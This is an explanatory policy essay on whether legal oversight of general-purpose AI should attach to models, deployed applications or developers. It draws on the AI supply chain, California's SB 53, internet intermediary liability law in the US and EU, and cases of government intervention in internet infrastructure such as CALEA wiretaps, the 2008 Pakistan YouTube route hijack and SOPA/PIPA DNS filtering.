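# Should oversight of general-purpose AI attach to models or to deployed applications?

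## What can oversight of general-purpose AI attach to?

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do a wide range of tasks and that companies can build into many products. *The value chain of general-purpose AI* (Küspert, Moës and Dunlop, 2023) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 was already running inside more than 600 applications in early 2023, with over 100 intended purposes among them. Lawmakers who want to limit the harm such a model can do have to decide whether to place legal duties on the model, on the products and uses that people make from it, or on the company that trained it. Several companies are usually involved between training a model and delivering its output to a reader, and each knows and controls a different part of that process.

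### From training data to end user

The company that trains a general-purpose model is the model developer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by an international group of experts, describes how a developer builds a model. The developer first collects and cleans a very large stock of text, images and other data. During pre-training, which takes weeks or months, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run the data through the model and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine what it does with an input. Whoever holds the weights can run and alter the model. The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further to change its behaviour or skills, for instance by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

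A base model is a general-purpose model before other companies adapt it or build on it. (Engineers often use the term only for a model straight after pre-training, before any fine-tuning.) A deployed application is the finished product or service that people use. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Some of this software makes the product safer, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. Some of it makes the product more capable, such as "scaffolding", which lets a model plan, use tools and work through a task in many steps. A model with scaffolding is an AI agent.

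A company that adapts another company's model, or builds an application on it, is a downstream developer. It may fine-tune the model further on its own data, or leave the weights unchanged and work only with instructions, documents and filters. The deployer is the organisation that uses the application in its own work, and the end user is the person who types the request. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) adds the recipient, who experiences what the AI does without having had any part in it. A job applicant whose CV a program rejects is a recipient.

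One company can fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does when it trains GPT-5 and also builds and runs ChatGPT. In other cases, two or three downstream developers may work on the same application in sequence. A developer can also use a model internally before anyone outside the company has access, in which case there is no downstream developer or customer.

### Hosted access and downloadable weights

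How much a developer can see and change after release depends on who holds the weights.

Under hosted access, the model's weights stay on servers that the developer controls. Customers send requests over the internet, either through an app or through an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets other companies' software exchange data with the model. According to Küspert and colleagues, the developer can set conditions for access, log requests, look for patterns of misuse, restrict a customer and improve the model using what it learns. When the developer fixes a fault, every customer gets the fix. Customers see the model's outputs but cannot inspect its internals, and the developer may limit how far they can test or retrain it. Some hosts sell fine-tuning as a service. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the developer supplies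 the model and the computing power, and the downstream firm supplies data and knowledge of its field. The fine-tuned model still runs as an online service, so the host can switch it off.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. A downstream developer's only contact with the original developer may be that download. It can then inspect the weights, change them and run the model on its own machines, if it can afford them, without sending sensitive data to anyone else. The original developer sees none of this. It can publish a better version, but it cannot recall the old one or make anyone switch. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a real barrier to casual misuse, though not to someone who has kept a copy.

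Anyone with the weights can fine-tune away the refusals that the developer trained in. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), careful filtering of the training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove, and it has to happen before the model exists. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) emphasizes design and training decisions because the developer cannot revise them once the weights are public.

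The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out seven degrees of openness, from models that no outsider can use to releases in which weights, data and code are all free to use and modify. Open-weight models may also have a host, because many downstream developers prefer to rent computing power than buy it, and run the models on a cloud company's platform. The cloud company can then log the traffic and close an account, but it did not train the model and may never have tested it.

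### One model in three products

Suppose a developer offers one model through an API, and three companies turn it into a coding assistant, a CV-screening tool and a companion chatbot. The developer knows the model's limitations and many of the ways it fails. It does not know how people will use the model, as Reed and colleagues point out. The companies that customise the model are often smaller and less technically able, but they work in the settings where harm occurs. The organisations that use these products understand their own purposes best, but may never hear of faults found by the developer or the companies that customised the model.

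In the coding assistant, the downstream developer writes scaffolding that lets the model read files, run commands and try again when a test fails. This developer knows which tools the agent has and which actions need a person's approval, and can change both without changing the model's weights. The deployer, perhaps a hospital's IT department, knows which folders hold patient records and can keep the agent out of them. Neither is well placed to discover whether the model sometimes repeats confidential text from its training data, and neither can train a hosted model to stop doing so unless the model developer allows it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives this as a case where one repair to the model is more reliable than separate safeguards in every agent built on it. All three companies also face the difficulty that nobody has a full list of the agent's actions in advance, because the user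 sets the goal but the agent chooses the means.

With the CV-screening tool, the vendor and the employer hold most of the important facts. The vendor fine-tunes the model on past hiring decisions, knows what those records contain and can retrain on better ones. The employer knows the vacancy, the pool of applicants and whether a person reads the CVs the tool rejects. To find out whether the tool rejects older applicants more often than it should, someone needs to compare the vendor's data with the employer's results. The model developer may see CVs passing through its servers, but it has no record of who got the job. It could try to reduce bias in the model generally, or ban the model's use for recruitment in its terms of use. The law can also change a company's role in the chain. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer explain in *Global AI Governance* that, under the EU AI Act, a firm that adapts a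 general-purpose system for recruitment may take on the duties of a provider, the Act's word for the company that makes the system.

A real case involving a companion chatbot is Kumma, a talking teddy bear from the Singapore toymaker FoloToy. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that the bear had told researchers how to find and light matches and, when prompted, had talked in depth about sex. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI, whose model the toy was using, then suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies. A host can suspend a customer within days. But outsiders exposed the problem by testing the finished toy, and the suspension cut off OpenAI's model without removing the toy itself. AFP reported that Kumma was running on a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company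 ByteDance. Futurism found that customers could choose the bear's model on a web portal and that the options included two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1, so the suspension seemed to have ended within weeks. FoloToy had meanwhile added safeguards to the application, and by its account PIRG found the bear "better behaved" when it tested again. If the toy had run on downloaded weights, no developer would have had an account to suspend.

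### Four choices in the words "attach to"

Choosing whether oversight attaches to the model or to the application involves several decisions. A legislator must decide what triggers a rule, who must comply with it, when it applies and what a regulator can order, and deciding one does not settle the others.

A trigger is what determines whether a rule applies. It can be a property of the model, such as its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train it). It can also be a use, such as hiring, or a fact about a company, such as its revenue.

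A law can place duties on parties other than the one whose activity triggers it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models above a certain training compute. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine schemes for governing advanced AI from the Washington think tank CSIS, the bill would have put obligations on the developers of those models, companies that provide computing power, and auditors.

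The events that the law can cover depend on when its duties begin. Duties can begin when training starts, when the developer first uses the model internally, when the developer releases it, or only when somebody puts an application into use. A duty that begins at release does not apply to a model that its developer never releases.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe a wide range of requirements that a regulator can impose. The lightest is disclosure, and the strictest resembles nuclear regulation, with operating licences and continuous inspection. Between these are duties to adopt a risk protocol, appoint a chief risk officer or engage independent safety auditors. SB 1047 contained a requirement on shutting models down, but CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York had kept it.

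Laws can mix these choices. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a statute whose trigger is a property of a model but whose duties concern the company's procedures. SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, comes close to this. Under the definitions in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the law covers a company that trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any used in later fine-tuning by the same developer. The law adds a company test to this model test, with heavier duties if the company and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

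Those heavier duties mostly govern the firm's conduct. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, secures unreleased weights and ensures that its staff carry the framework out. It must also publish a report with each new release and send the state's emergency office a confidential summary of any risk assessments for internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. It must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, and if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state has comparatively little power over the model itself, since the law sets no safety standard that a model must meet and caps civil penalties at $1 million. SB 53 is a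 mix of model regulation and company regulation.

### Model-level, use-level and developer-level oversight

Three broad positions run through the debate, and their names refer mainly to the trigger.

Model-level oversight means duties triggered by a model's existence or properties, however it is used. Training compute is the usual test, and SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations is the best-known American proposal. Supporters want the developer to bear the burden of compliance so that users can deploy the model as they see fit. LawAI, a legal research institute, takes a qualified version of this view. For now, it prefers compute thresholds to tests based on the developer, and it would combine the thresholds with other measures.

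Use-level oversight imposes duties based on what an application does or where people use it. The same rule may cover both a narrow statistical program and a general-purpose model. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and business users of AI wherever a system's decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to services such as banking or health care, or to employment. Other American state bills target companion chatbots or mental health treatment (ZwillGen, 2025). On this view, developers should be free to experiment with models, and the law should apply when someone uses one for a particular purpose.

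Developer-level oversight means duties triggered by features of the company, such as its revenue or research spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this entity-based regulation and give the example of a threshold of $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. A company above the threshold would be accountable for its risky activities as a whole, including how it protects algorithmic secrets and monitors for sabotage by its own staff. They propose this only for the most advanced AI and allow for other rules alongside it. Under such a law, a company would have the same duties whether it had trained a new model or altered an old one.

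## Why did internet law mostly leave the infrastructure alone?

Internet law is a major precedent for use-level oversight. Since the 1990s, American and European lawmakers have mostly held people responsible for what they say and do online, and have placed few duties on the companies that run the underlying cables, networks and addressing systems. They did so partly because engineers had built a network that can deliver data without anyone in the middle interpreting it, and partly because they feared that lawsuits over users' behaviour would deter the companies building it. Both ideas shaped the rules on intermediary liability, which determine when a company is legally responsible for other people's content that it carries or hosts.

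### Layers and endpoints

The internet works in layers. Solum and Chung (2004), in *The Layers Principle*, count six. The top layer is content, meaning the words and images people exchange, and the next is the application, such as the web. The transport layer breaks data into packets, the Internet Protocol layer handles their flow across networks, and the link layer connects a user's computer to the physical layer of copper wire, optical cable and satellite links. A photograph passes down through these layers on the sender's side and up through them on the recipient's. A router along the way uses the address on each packet to forward it, and can do so correctly whether the packet contains part of a photograph, a bank transfer or a threat.

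The engineering argument for keeping the middle of a network simple is older than the web. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) discusses where in a system to put functions such as error checking. Its main example is a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. The disk at A may misread the file, a program may miscopy it, the network may lose a packet, or either computer may crash. A network that guaranteed perfect delivery would remove only one of these dangers, so the program would still have to check the finished copy. It can do this with a checksum, a number calculated from the file's contents. Computer B reads back its stored copy, recalculates the checksum and sends it to A. If it differs from the original file's checksum, the program tries again. This check catches network errors along with the others, so perfect reliability inside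 the network would add work without making the result more correct.

At MIT, for example, gateways between local networks checked each packet on every hop, so programmers assumed that transmission was reliable. But nothing protected the data while it was inside a gateway, and one faulty machine swapped a pair of bytes about once per million bytes. This corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

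Saltzer and colleagues conclude that a function belongs at the endpoints when only the application there has the knowledge to perform it completely. If a designer puts it lower down, every application incurs the overhead, including those that do not need the function, and the lower level may have too little information to do it well. They still see a role for some functions inside the network. Some error checking inside an unreliable network saves a great deal of time, because without it a long file would rarely arrive intact on the first attempt. Encrypting all traffic as it enters the network can also stop a misbehaving user or program from leaking readable data, which encryption by the applications cannot guarantee.

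Legal scholars later borrowed the idea of layers, though not always to argue for leaving the lower ones alone. *From Consumers to Users* (Benkler, 2000) reduced them to three: physical infrastructure (wires, cable and radio spectrum), logical infrastructure (software) and content. Benkler was writing about who controls communication, not who is liable for harm. People could now publish for themselves, and he feared that companies with power over any one layer would turn them back into a passive audience. He wanted regulators to prevent this by securing access to shared resources at all three layers.

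Solum and Chung drew a more restrictive lesson for regulators, which they call the layers principle. They say the law should respect the integrity of the layers. A rule should preserve the separation between layers that engineers designed into the network, and it should act as close as possible to the layer where it is meant to have its effect, so a problem with content calls for a rule about content.

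Solum and Chung first argue that rules which cross layers inherently restrict both too much and too little. If a government cuts its country's physical link to the rest of the internet to keep out pornography, it also blocks baseball scores and scholarly papers, while determined users can still reach the pornography by satellite or an international phone call. Their second argument is that a network open to any application lowers the cost of invention. Tim Berners-Lee could build the World Wide Web on top of the existing internet, and in a less open network his work would have cost far more or might never have happened. One exception would do little damage, since programmers can work around it, but many together would do a great deal, and no judge can foresee which inventions they would prevent. Solum and Chung therefore propose a strong presumption against layer-crossing rules. A regulator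 could overcome it by showing a compelling interest, such as a serious threat to national defence, and by considering alternatives that don't cross layers.

The argument about fit is the better supported of the two, because it follows from how packets travel. It is strongest at the bottom of the network and weaker near the top, where a company that stores a post can delete it without affecting anything else. Solum and Chung admit that they lack a strong empirical basis for treating the value of lost internet innovations as incalculable. Princeton CITP's *Layers*, which reviewed an early version of their paper, agreed that layering is central to any well-designed multipurpose network but found their link between layering and the end-to-end argument weaker. The main liability statutes were already in force by 2004, so the layers principle is a later justification for rules that legislators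 had adopted for more mixed reasons.

### Section 230 and the unlawful post

Suppose a woman falsely writes on a neighbourhood forum that a local baker knowingly sold contaminated bread, and illustrates her post with a picture copied from a photographer's website. The baker has a claim for defamation and the photographer has one for copyright infringement. Three kinds of company helped the post reach its readers. The forum stores it, a caching service keeps temporary copies to speed up delivery, and internet access providers carry the packets.

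American defamation law traditionally separated publishers from distributors. A newspaper is liable for a libel it prints, while a bookshop is liable only if it knew or had reason to know what it was selling. When courts applied this distinction online, services could reduce their legal risk by not reviewing what users posted. In 1991 a federal court treated CompuServe, which did not review what appeared on its forums, as a distributor. In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy, which did screen messages, as a publisher.

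Congress reversed that incentive in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, the section's title in the U.S. Code, bars treating a provider or user of an online service "as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A separate clause protects providers that remove material in good faith because they find it objectionable. Covered services include those that connect people to the internet and those that run on top of it, so an access provider and a forum get the same protection. Section 230 has never shielded anyone from federal criminal law or intellectual property claims. It also does not protect whoever is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information, which is why its application to text written by a chatbot is disputed.

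Section 230 left open whether a service could still be liable as a distributor after being told about a libel. Kenneth Zeran's case settled the point for most courts. In 1995 an anonymous user of America Online (AOL) advertised T-shirts with offensive slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Zeran's telephone number. Wilkinson's (1997) opinion for a federal appeals court, *Zeran v. America Online*, records Zeran's complaint that AOL had been slow to remove the messages, had refused to post retractions and had failed to screen for new postings. Zeran argued that Section 230 did not protect a company that had received notice. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Zeran v. America Online, Inc*, the court rejected this argument, holding that notice did not turn AOL from a publisher into a distributor. The Encyclopedia adds that the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in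 1998 and that many other federal courts followed the ruling.

The court was mainly concerned about the effect of liability on speech. The judges thought that services facing liability for every message might severely restrict what people could post, according to *Zeran v. America Online, Inc*, a summary by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation. Critics answered that Congress had wanted to encourage screening, and that a company has less reason to screen if it isn't liable even after being notified about a message. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* makes this criticism, noting that the law was meant to encourage blocking certain adult content, but the court read it as broadly promoting free speech.

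The forum can therefore ignore the baker's proof that the accusation is false. A suit against the forum, the caching service or the access provider would fail. The baker's remaining remedy is to sue the author, if a court can help identify her and she has money to pay.

### Notice and takedown for the copied photograph

The photographer is in a different position. In 1998 Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), whose Section 512 offers online companies a "safe harbor", a defence against paying damages for their users' copyright infringement. The motive was similar to Section 230's. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* explains that Congress feared crippling liability would stifle investment in the internet. But Section 512 protects companies only if they meet certain conditions, which depend on their function.

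An access provider faces the lightest conditions. *Title 17* of the U.S. Code protects it only if somebody else starts the transmission and the provider carries it automatically, without choosing the material or changing its content. The provider keeps this protection even if it learns that a particular transmission was unlawful, and it has nothing stored that it could remove. It must also have a policy of ending the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances".

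To keep its protection, the forum must remove the photograph quickly once it knows that the copy is infringing or becomes aware of facts that make this apparent. It must do the same when it receives a proper notice, which identifies the work and the copy and includes a statement of good faith. It also loses the protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.

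The author can contest the removal. If she declares under penalty of perjury that it was a mistake, the forum must restore the photograph between 10 and 14 business days later, unless the photographer has gone to court. A forum that does not restore it loses its protection against a claim by the author. Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice or a counter-notice is liable for the damage it causes. The caching service must delete its copy after a notice only if the original site has already removed the photograph or a court has ordered its removal.

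So in the United States the photograph comes down but the false accusation stays up. Section 512 also lets copyright owners like the photographer get a subpoena from a court clerk to identify the author, a shortcut the baker does not have.

### The European Union's graded exemptions

The EU chose one set of exemptions from liability for nearly every kind of unlawful content. The E-Commerce Directive of 2000 divided intermediaries into those that merely carry data, cache it or host it. A carrier, or "mere conduit", is exempt if it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or alter the information. A caching service must remove its copy once it knows that the original has gone or that a court or authority has ordered its removal. A host is exempt while it has no actual knowledge of unlawful content, and must act quickly once it does. The directive also barred governments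 from imposing a general duty to monitor what users send or store.

The Digital Services Act of 2022, which has applied in full since February 2024, kept these exemptions and the ban on general monitoring. It also made clear that a company does not lose its exemption merely because it voluntarily looks for unlawful material. Both the baker and the photographer can now use the forum's notice system. A notice counts as giving the forum knowledge if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The copied photograph may be easy to judge, but the forum's staff may be unable to tell whether the baker knowingly sold contaminated bread, so the baker's notice may leave the exemption in place.

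If the forum removes the post, it must give the author its reasons and, unless it is a small business, a way to complain. If the forum keeps the post knowing it is unlawful, it loses the exemption, but the baker must still prove a claim under national law. The access provider remains exempt throughout, though a court can order it to help stop an infringement. Copyright is an exception, because a 2019 directive makes large sites for sharing copyrighted works, such as YouTube, directly responsible for what users upload unless they make serious efforts to license or block it.

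The Digital Services Act adds heavier duties for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. At least once a year, they must assess how their design, including the algorithms that choose what people see, contributes to risks such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors. They must then reduce those risks, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. These duties apply whether or not anyone complains about a post. If the neighbourhood forum were this large and its algorithm kept promoting false accusations because they attracted readers, the Commission could investigate that pattern even if no victim had complained. Access providers have no comparable duties, however many customers they serve.

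### The Supreme Court on knowing and failing to act

Two recent American rulings protected intermediaries without relying on Section 230 or the DMCA defence. The first arose from a 2017 attack on the Reina nightclub in Istanbul, where a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal statute that allows claims against those who aid and abet terrorism. The family alleged that the companies had knowingly let ISIS recruit and raise funds on their platforms, and that their algorithms had recommended ISIS material.

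In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the court unanimously held that the family had not alleged the kind of knowing and substantial help that would make the companies participants in the attack, according to the court's own summary on Justia. It accepted that the family had alleged that ISIS committed a wrong and that the companies were aware of playing some role in its activities. But nobody claimed that ISIS had used the platforms to plan the attack or had received special treatment from them. The court compared creating a social media platform with creating email or mobile phones, and it described the recommendation algorithms as part of the "infrastructure" through which all content passes. It found no duty to cut off customers after discovering that they were using a service for illicit purposes. As Howe explains in *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content*, the ruling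 let the justices avoid deciding the scope of Section 230 in a companion case.

The comparison with email is less convincing for the algorithms than for the platforms. A telephone company connects the number a caller dials, whereas a recommendation algorithm selects material the user has not asked for. The court could treat the two alike because the family's complaint described algorithms that matched any content with any interested user. A complaint with evidence that a company favoured a particular kind of harmful content would be a different case.

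The second ruling concerned internet access. Sony and other music companies hired a firm, MarkMonitor, to trace illegal copying to IP addresses. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent 163,148 notices to Cox Communications, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Cox's system of warnings and suspensions could end in termination after 13 notices. The company terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement in the period covered by the suit, but disconnected hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, or roughly $100,000 for each of 10,017 works.

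On 25 March 2026 all nine justices rejected that liability. The majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) holds that a company is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing either that the company encouraged infringement, as the makers of some file-sharing software had done in the *Grokster* case of 2005, or that the service has no substantial lawful use. The court had applied the second test in 1984 to Sony's Betamax video recorder, which people could use to copy programmes for sale but also to record them lawfully and watch them later. Internet access has lawful uses and Cox had discouraged infringement, so it was not liable merely for knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it.

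The safe harbour had not protected Cox, because an earlier decision had ruled it out for the relevant period. Sony argued that Congress would have had no reason to create such a defence if access providers were not liable for serving known infringers. The majority replied that the DMCA creates defences and imposes no liability of its own. That is a sound reading of the text, but it has a serious practical consequence. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win because Sony could not prove that Cox had intended to help infringers, but she thought the majority had consigned the safe harbour to "obsolescence". An access provider could now sell a connection, without becoming liable, to a customer who said that a competitor had just cut him off for piracy. Cox's lawyer conceded in argument that the safe harbour would do nothing under the rule Cox was proposing.

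The ruling probably reaches beyond access providers. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) says the majority seemingly rejected a test that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years, under which knowing about an infringement and materially contributing to it was enough for liability. *Supreme Court Scales Back Copyright Contributory Liability for Online Services* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, concludes that the decision also covers social media and content platforms. If so, the photographer's notice matters less than it did. A forum that ignores it loses the safe harbour but may no longer need it. The forum could still be liable if it profits directly from infringement that it could supervise, a separate ground that the court did not consider.

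### Growth, speech and people without a remedy

Supporters credit immunity with much of the modern internet's growth, but it is hard to show how much of that growth immunity caused. When Congress passed Section 230, it declared in the U.S. Code that the internet had "flourished" with a minimum of government regulation, which described the years before the immunity existed. EFF (2023) argues that without Section 230 many platforms would filter heavily and others would host no user content at all, noting that users uploaded 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute in 2022. Nobody could review that volume before publication. But EFF is an advocacy group predicting the effects of repeal, and repeal is not the only alternative to the current law.

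American platforms had nearly complete protection from liability for defamatory uploads but only conditional protection for uploads that infringed copyright, and YouTube still became enormous under copyright's notice-and-takedown rule. European users also filled social media with posts under a rule that requires hosts to act on unlawful content they know about. These cases suggest that user content can flourish when hosts have some duty to respond. Immunity may still have mattered, since the largest platforms grew up in an American market with more capital and a more generous rule for most kinds of speech.

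There is better evidence that companies retreat when liability expands. In March 2018, after Congress voted to remove part of Section 230's protection in sex-trafficking cases, the classified-advertising site Craigslist closed its whole personals section, including advertisements that had nothing to do with trafficking. The judges in *Zeran* had feared this reaction. But Craigslist was responding to the threat of criminal prosecution and civil suits, with severe penalties, so its decision is weaker evidence of how companies would respond to a simple duty to remove a post after notice.

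The harms of immunity are easier to identify, because they appear in the lawsuits that courts dismissed. In *Doe v. AOL*, a mother sued after a man used AOL's chat rooms to market images of her son's sexual abuse. She alleged that AOL had received complaints about him but had neither warned nor suspended him. The lower courts followed *Zeran* and dismissed her claim, and in 2001 the Florida Supreme Court upheld the dismissal four to three. By 2018 Congress had concluded that some websites promoting prostitution had been "reckless" and had done nothing to prevent trafficking. It amended the law to allow certain civil claims and state prosecutions. The immunity had never barred federal prosecutions, and federal prosecutors seized Backpage, the best-known of these sites, days before the amendment became law.

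Copyright owners have also found that suing infringers is often a poor substitute for suing the infrastructure provider. The Supreme Court acknowledged in *Cox* that suing individual infringers "does little to stem the tide". After the ruling, the Recording Industry Association of America told the ABA Journal that policymakers should look closely at its impact. Leaving infrastructure alone works best when the law can reach someone else in the chain, but online that person is often anonymous, abroad or one of several million.

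### Knowledge and the means to act

A common explanation for these exemptions, that intermediaries did not know what they carried, fits only some of them. It fits hosts under Section 512 and EU law, whose protection weakens when they learn of an unlawful post. It does not explain Section 230, which protected AOL even after repeated complaints, or the exemption for carriers, which depends on their passing data along without selecting or changing it. In *Taamneh* and *Cox*, the companies won even though they had, or allegedly had, considerable general knowledge of unlawful use.

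An intermediary's ability to address a harm explains more of the pattern. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that Cox could match an address to an account but could not tell which person in a household, coffee shop or college dormitory had copied a song. Nor could it directly control how anyone used the connection. Its strongest response was to disconnect everyone who shared that connection. Solum and Chung predicted this poor fit for rules that address a content problem from near the bottom of the network. The forum, by contrast, can remove one photograph without affecting the rest of the site, and both Section 512 and EU law place their takedown duties mainly on hosts.

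This also helps explain why the exemption for infrastructure was never total. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires telephone and other carriers to build their networks so that they can carry out lawful wiretaps. Only the carrier can provide that access, and no rule about callers' behaviour could produce it, so Congress put the duty on the network. It also let carriers ask the federal communications regulator for help recovering the cost.

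## What happened when governments intervened in the infrastructure?

The wiretap mandate of 1994 is one of many cases in which governments have used internet infrastructure to deal with something people do online. Several of these interventions failed, and others succeeded but seriously harmed people who had done nothing wrong. In some of the more successful efforts, network operators and email companies acted on their own, without a government order.

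### Wiretaps and Salt Typhoon

The wiretap law, CALEA, covers both the content and the records of a customer's calls. Congress authorised $500 million to help carriers adapt older equipment, and in 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extended the duty to broadband and internet telephone services. The law has achieved its aim for traffic that carriers can read. It does not require carriers to decrypt messages that customers have encrypted themselves, so it gives police much less access to apps such as Signal.

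In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had entered the networks of AT&T, Verizon and other carriers and might have reached the systems that handle wiretaps. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed a month later that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and copied some information about court-ordered surveillance. They had also intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. A foreign government could use records of surveillance requests to learn which of its agents American investigators were watching.

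Official advisories describe the hackers exploiting known flaws in routers, and no public evidence shows that they got in through the wiretap systems. They could probably have entered without CALEA, but because of the law, there was something more valuable to find. Wiretap software was more directly involved in Greece in 2004 and 2005, when intruders switched on the interception functions in Vodafone's exchanges and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA obliges carriers to secure their networks, but a new majority withdrew the ruling that November.

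### How a block in Pakistan spread worldwide

CALEA leaves traffic flowing. Blocking a website means interfering with how the internet finds it.

A router reads a numerical IP address on each packet. Each network tells its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass the announcement on. In 2008, they did so largely on trust. The number after the slash in a block's name is the length of its prefix, the leading binary digits that all its addresses share. The older type of address has 32 binary digits, so a "/22" block contains 2^10, or 1,024, addresses, while a "/24" contains 2^8, or 256. When two announcements cover the same address, routers follow the one with the longer prefix, and therefore the smaller block.

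In February 2008 Pakistan's government decided to block YouTube because of a video it considered offensive. *YouTube Hijacked* (Brown, Underwood and Zmijewski, 2008) explains that Pakistan Telecom apparently set up a route inside its own network that discarded traffic for 208.65.153.0/24, the address block containing YouTube's web servers. This should have affected only people in Pakistan. But at 18:47 UTC on 24 February the company announced the route outside its network, and its upstream carrier, PCCW Global, passed it on. A reconstruction on CircleID notes that PCCW did not check whether the addresses belonged to its customer.

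YouTube was announcing only 208.65.152.0/22, the addresses from 208.65.152.0 to 208.65.155.255. Pakistan Telecom's announcement also covered one of YouTube's web addresses, 208.65.153.238, and had a longer prefix. Routers that received it therefore sent YouTube's visitors to Pakistan, even when YouTube's own servers were nearby. *YouTube Hijacking*, a case study by RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates addresses in Europe and the Middle East, shows that the false route spread to its full extent within two minutes.

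At 20:07 YouTube announced the same /24. The two routes were equally specific, so routers chose between them by other rules, such as the shortest path, and some kept sending traffic to Pakistan. Eleven minutes later YouTube announced two /25 blocks of 128 addresses each. These took priority wherever routers received them, but only 21 of the networks that share data with RIPE NCC received the /25 route, compared with 105 for the /24. PCCW ended the episode at 21:01 by withdrawing all of Pakistan Telecom's routes. RIPE NCC's data cannot show how many people lost access. The worldwide failure came from a mistake in carrying out the order, but the order required an operator to tamper with a system whose errors can cross borders in minutes.

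### Filtering domain names in the United States

American lawmakers proposed to block names instead of addresses. The domain name system (DNS) translates a name such as senate.gov into an IP address. The user's access provider usually runs the resolver, the computer that looks up the address. In 2011 the Senate's PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) and the House's Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) proposed court orders that would stop resolvers from directing users to foreign piracy sites.

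Five internet engineers wrote the best-known technical criticism of PIPA, *Security and Other Technical Concerns Raised by the DNS Filtering Requirements* (Crocker, Dagon and colleagues, 2011). They supported copyright enforcement but opposed DNS filtering as the method. They were particularly worried about DNSSEC, a security system that lets domain owners sign their records cryptographically so that software can detect forged answers. PIPA would have required resolvers to redirect users to a government notice. An application using DNSSEC would have to reject the redirect, because it would look exactly like the attack DNSSEC was built to stop. If the resolver instead returned no answer, the application could not tell whether a court order or a hacker had blocked the real one.

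Users could also avoid the filter by changing one computer setting to use another resolver. There were already tens of millions of open resolvers, and pirate sites could cheaply run their own, since a $1,000 server could answer more than 100,000 requests a second. Crocker and colleagues describe a teenager who switches resolvers to get pirated music on a computer that a parent later uses for online banking. The new resolver's operator could send the parent to a fake bank.

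Domain names can also be shared. Thousands of customers may each have a subdomain under one parent domain, so blocking the parent blocks them all. When American immigration and customs officials seized mooo.com in February 2011, they took down more than 84,000 subdomains by mistake.

Sponsors of both bills agreed in January 2012 to drop or reconsider the filtering provisions, shortly before Wikipedia and thousands of other sites blacked out their pages in protest. Congress then shelved the bills, so nobody could measure what the American filters would have done. Some of the engineers' fears now look overstated. Many countries have since filtered domain names without breaking the DNS, and ordinary browsers still rarely check DNSSEC signatures themselves.

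Evidence on how many people bypass a block is mixed. *90th Minute*, by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, cites a study which found that a Dutch court's order against The Pirate Bay did not change the share of the population using it. But the economist Brett Danaher and his colleagues found that when British courts blocked 53 piracy sites in 2014, visits to those sites fell by about 90% and total piracy among affected users fell by 22%. Their research centre received film industry funding, but the result is plausible because many people will not change a setting even if it is easy, especially when the obvious alternatives disappear at the same time.

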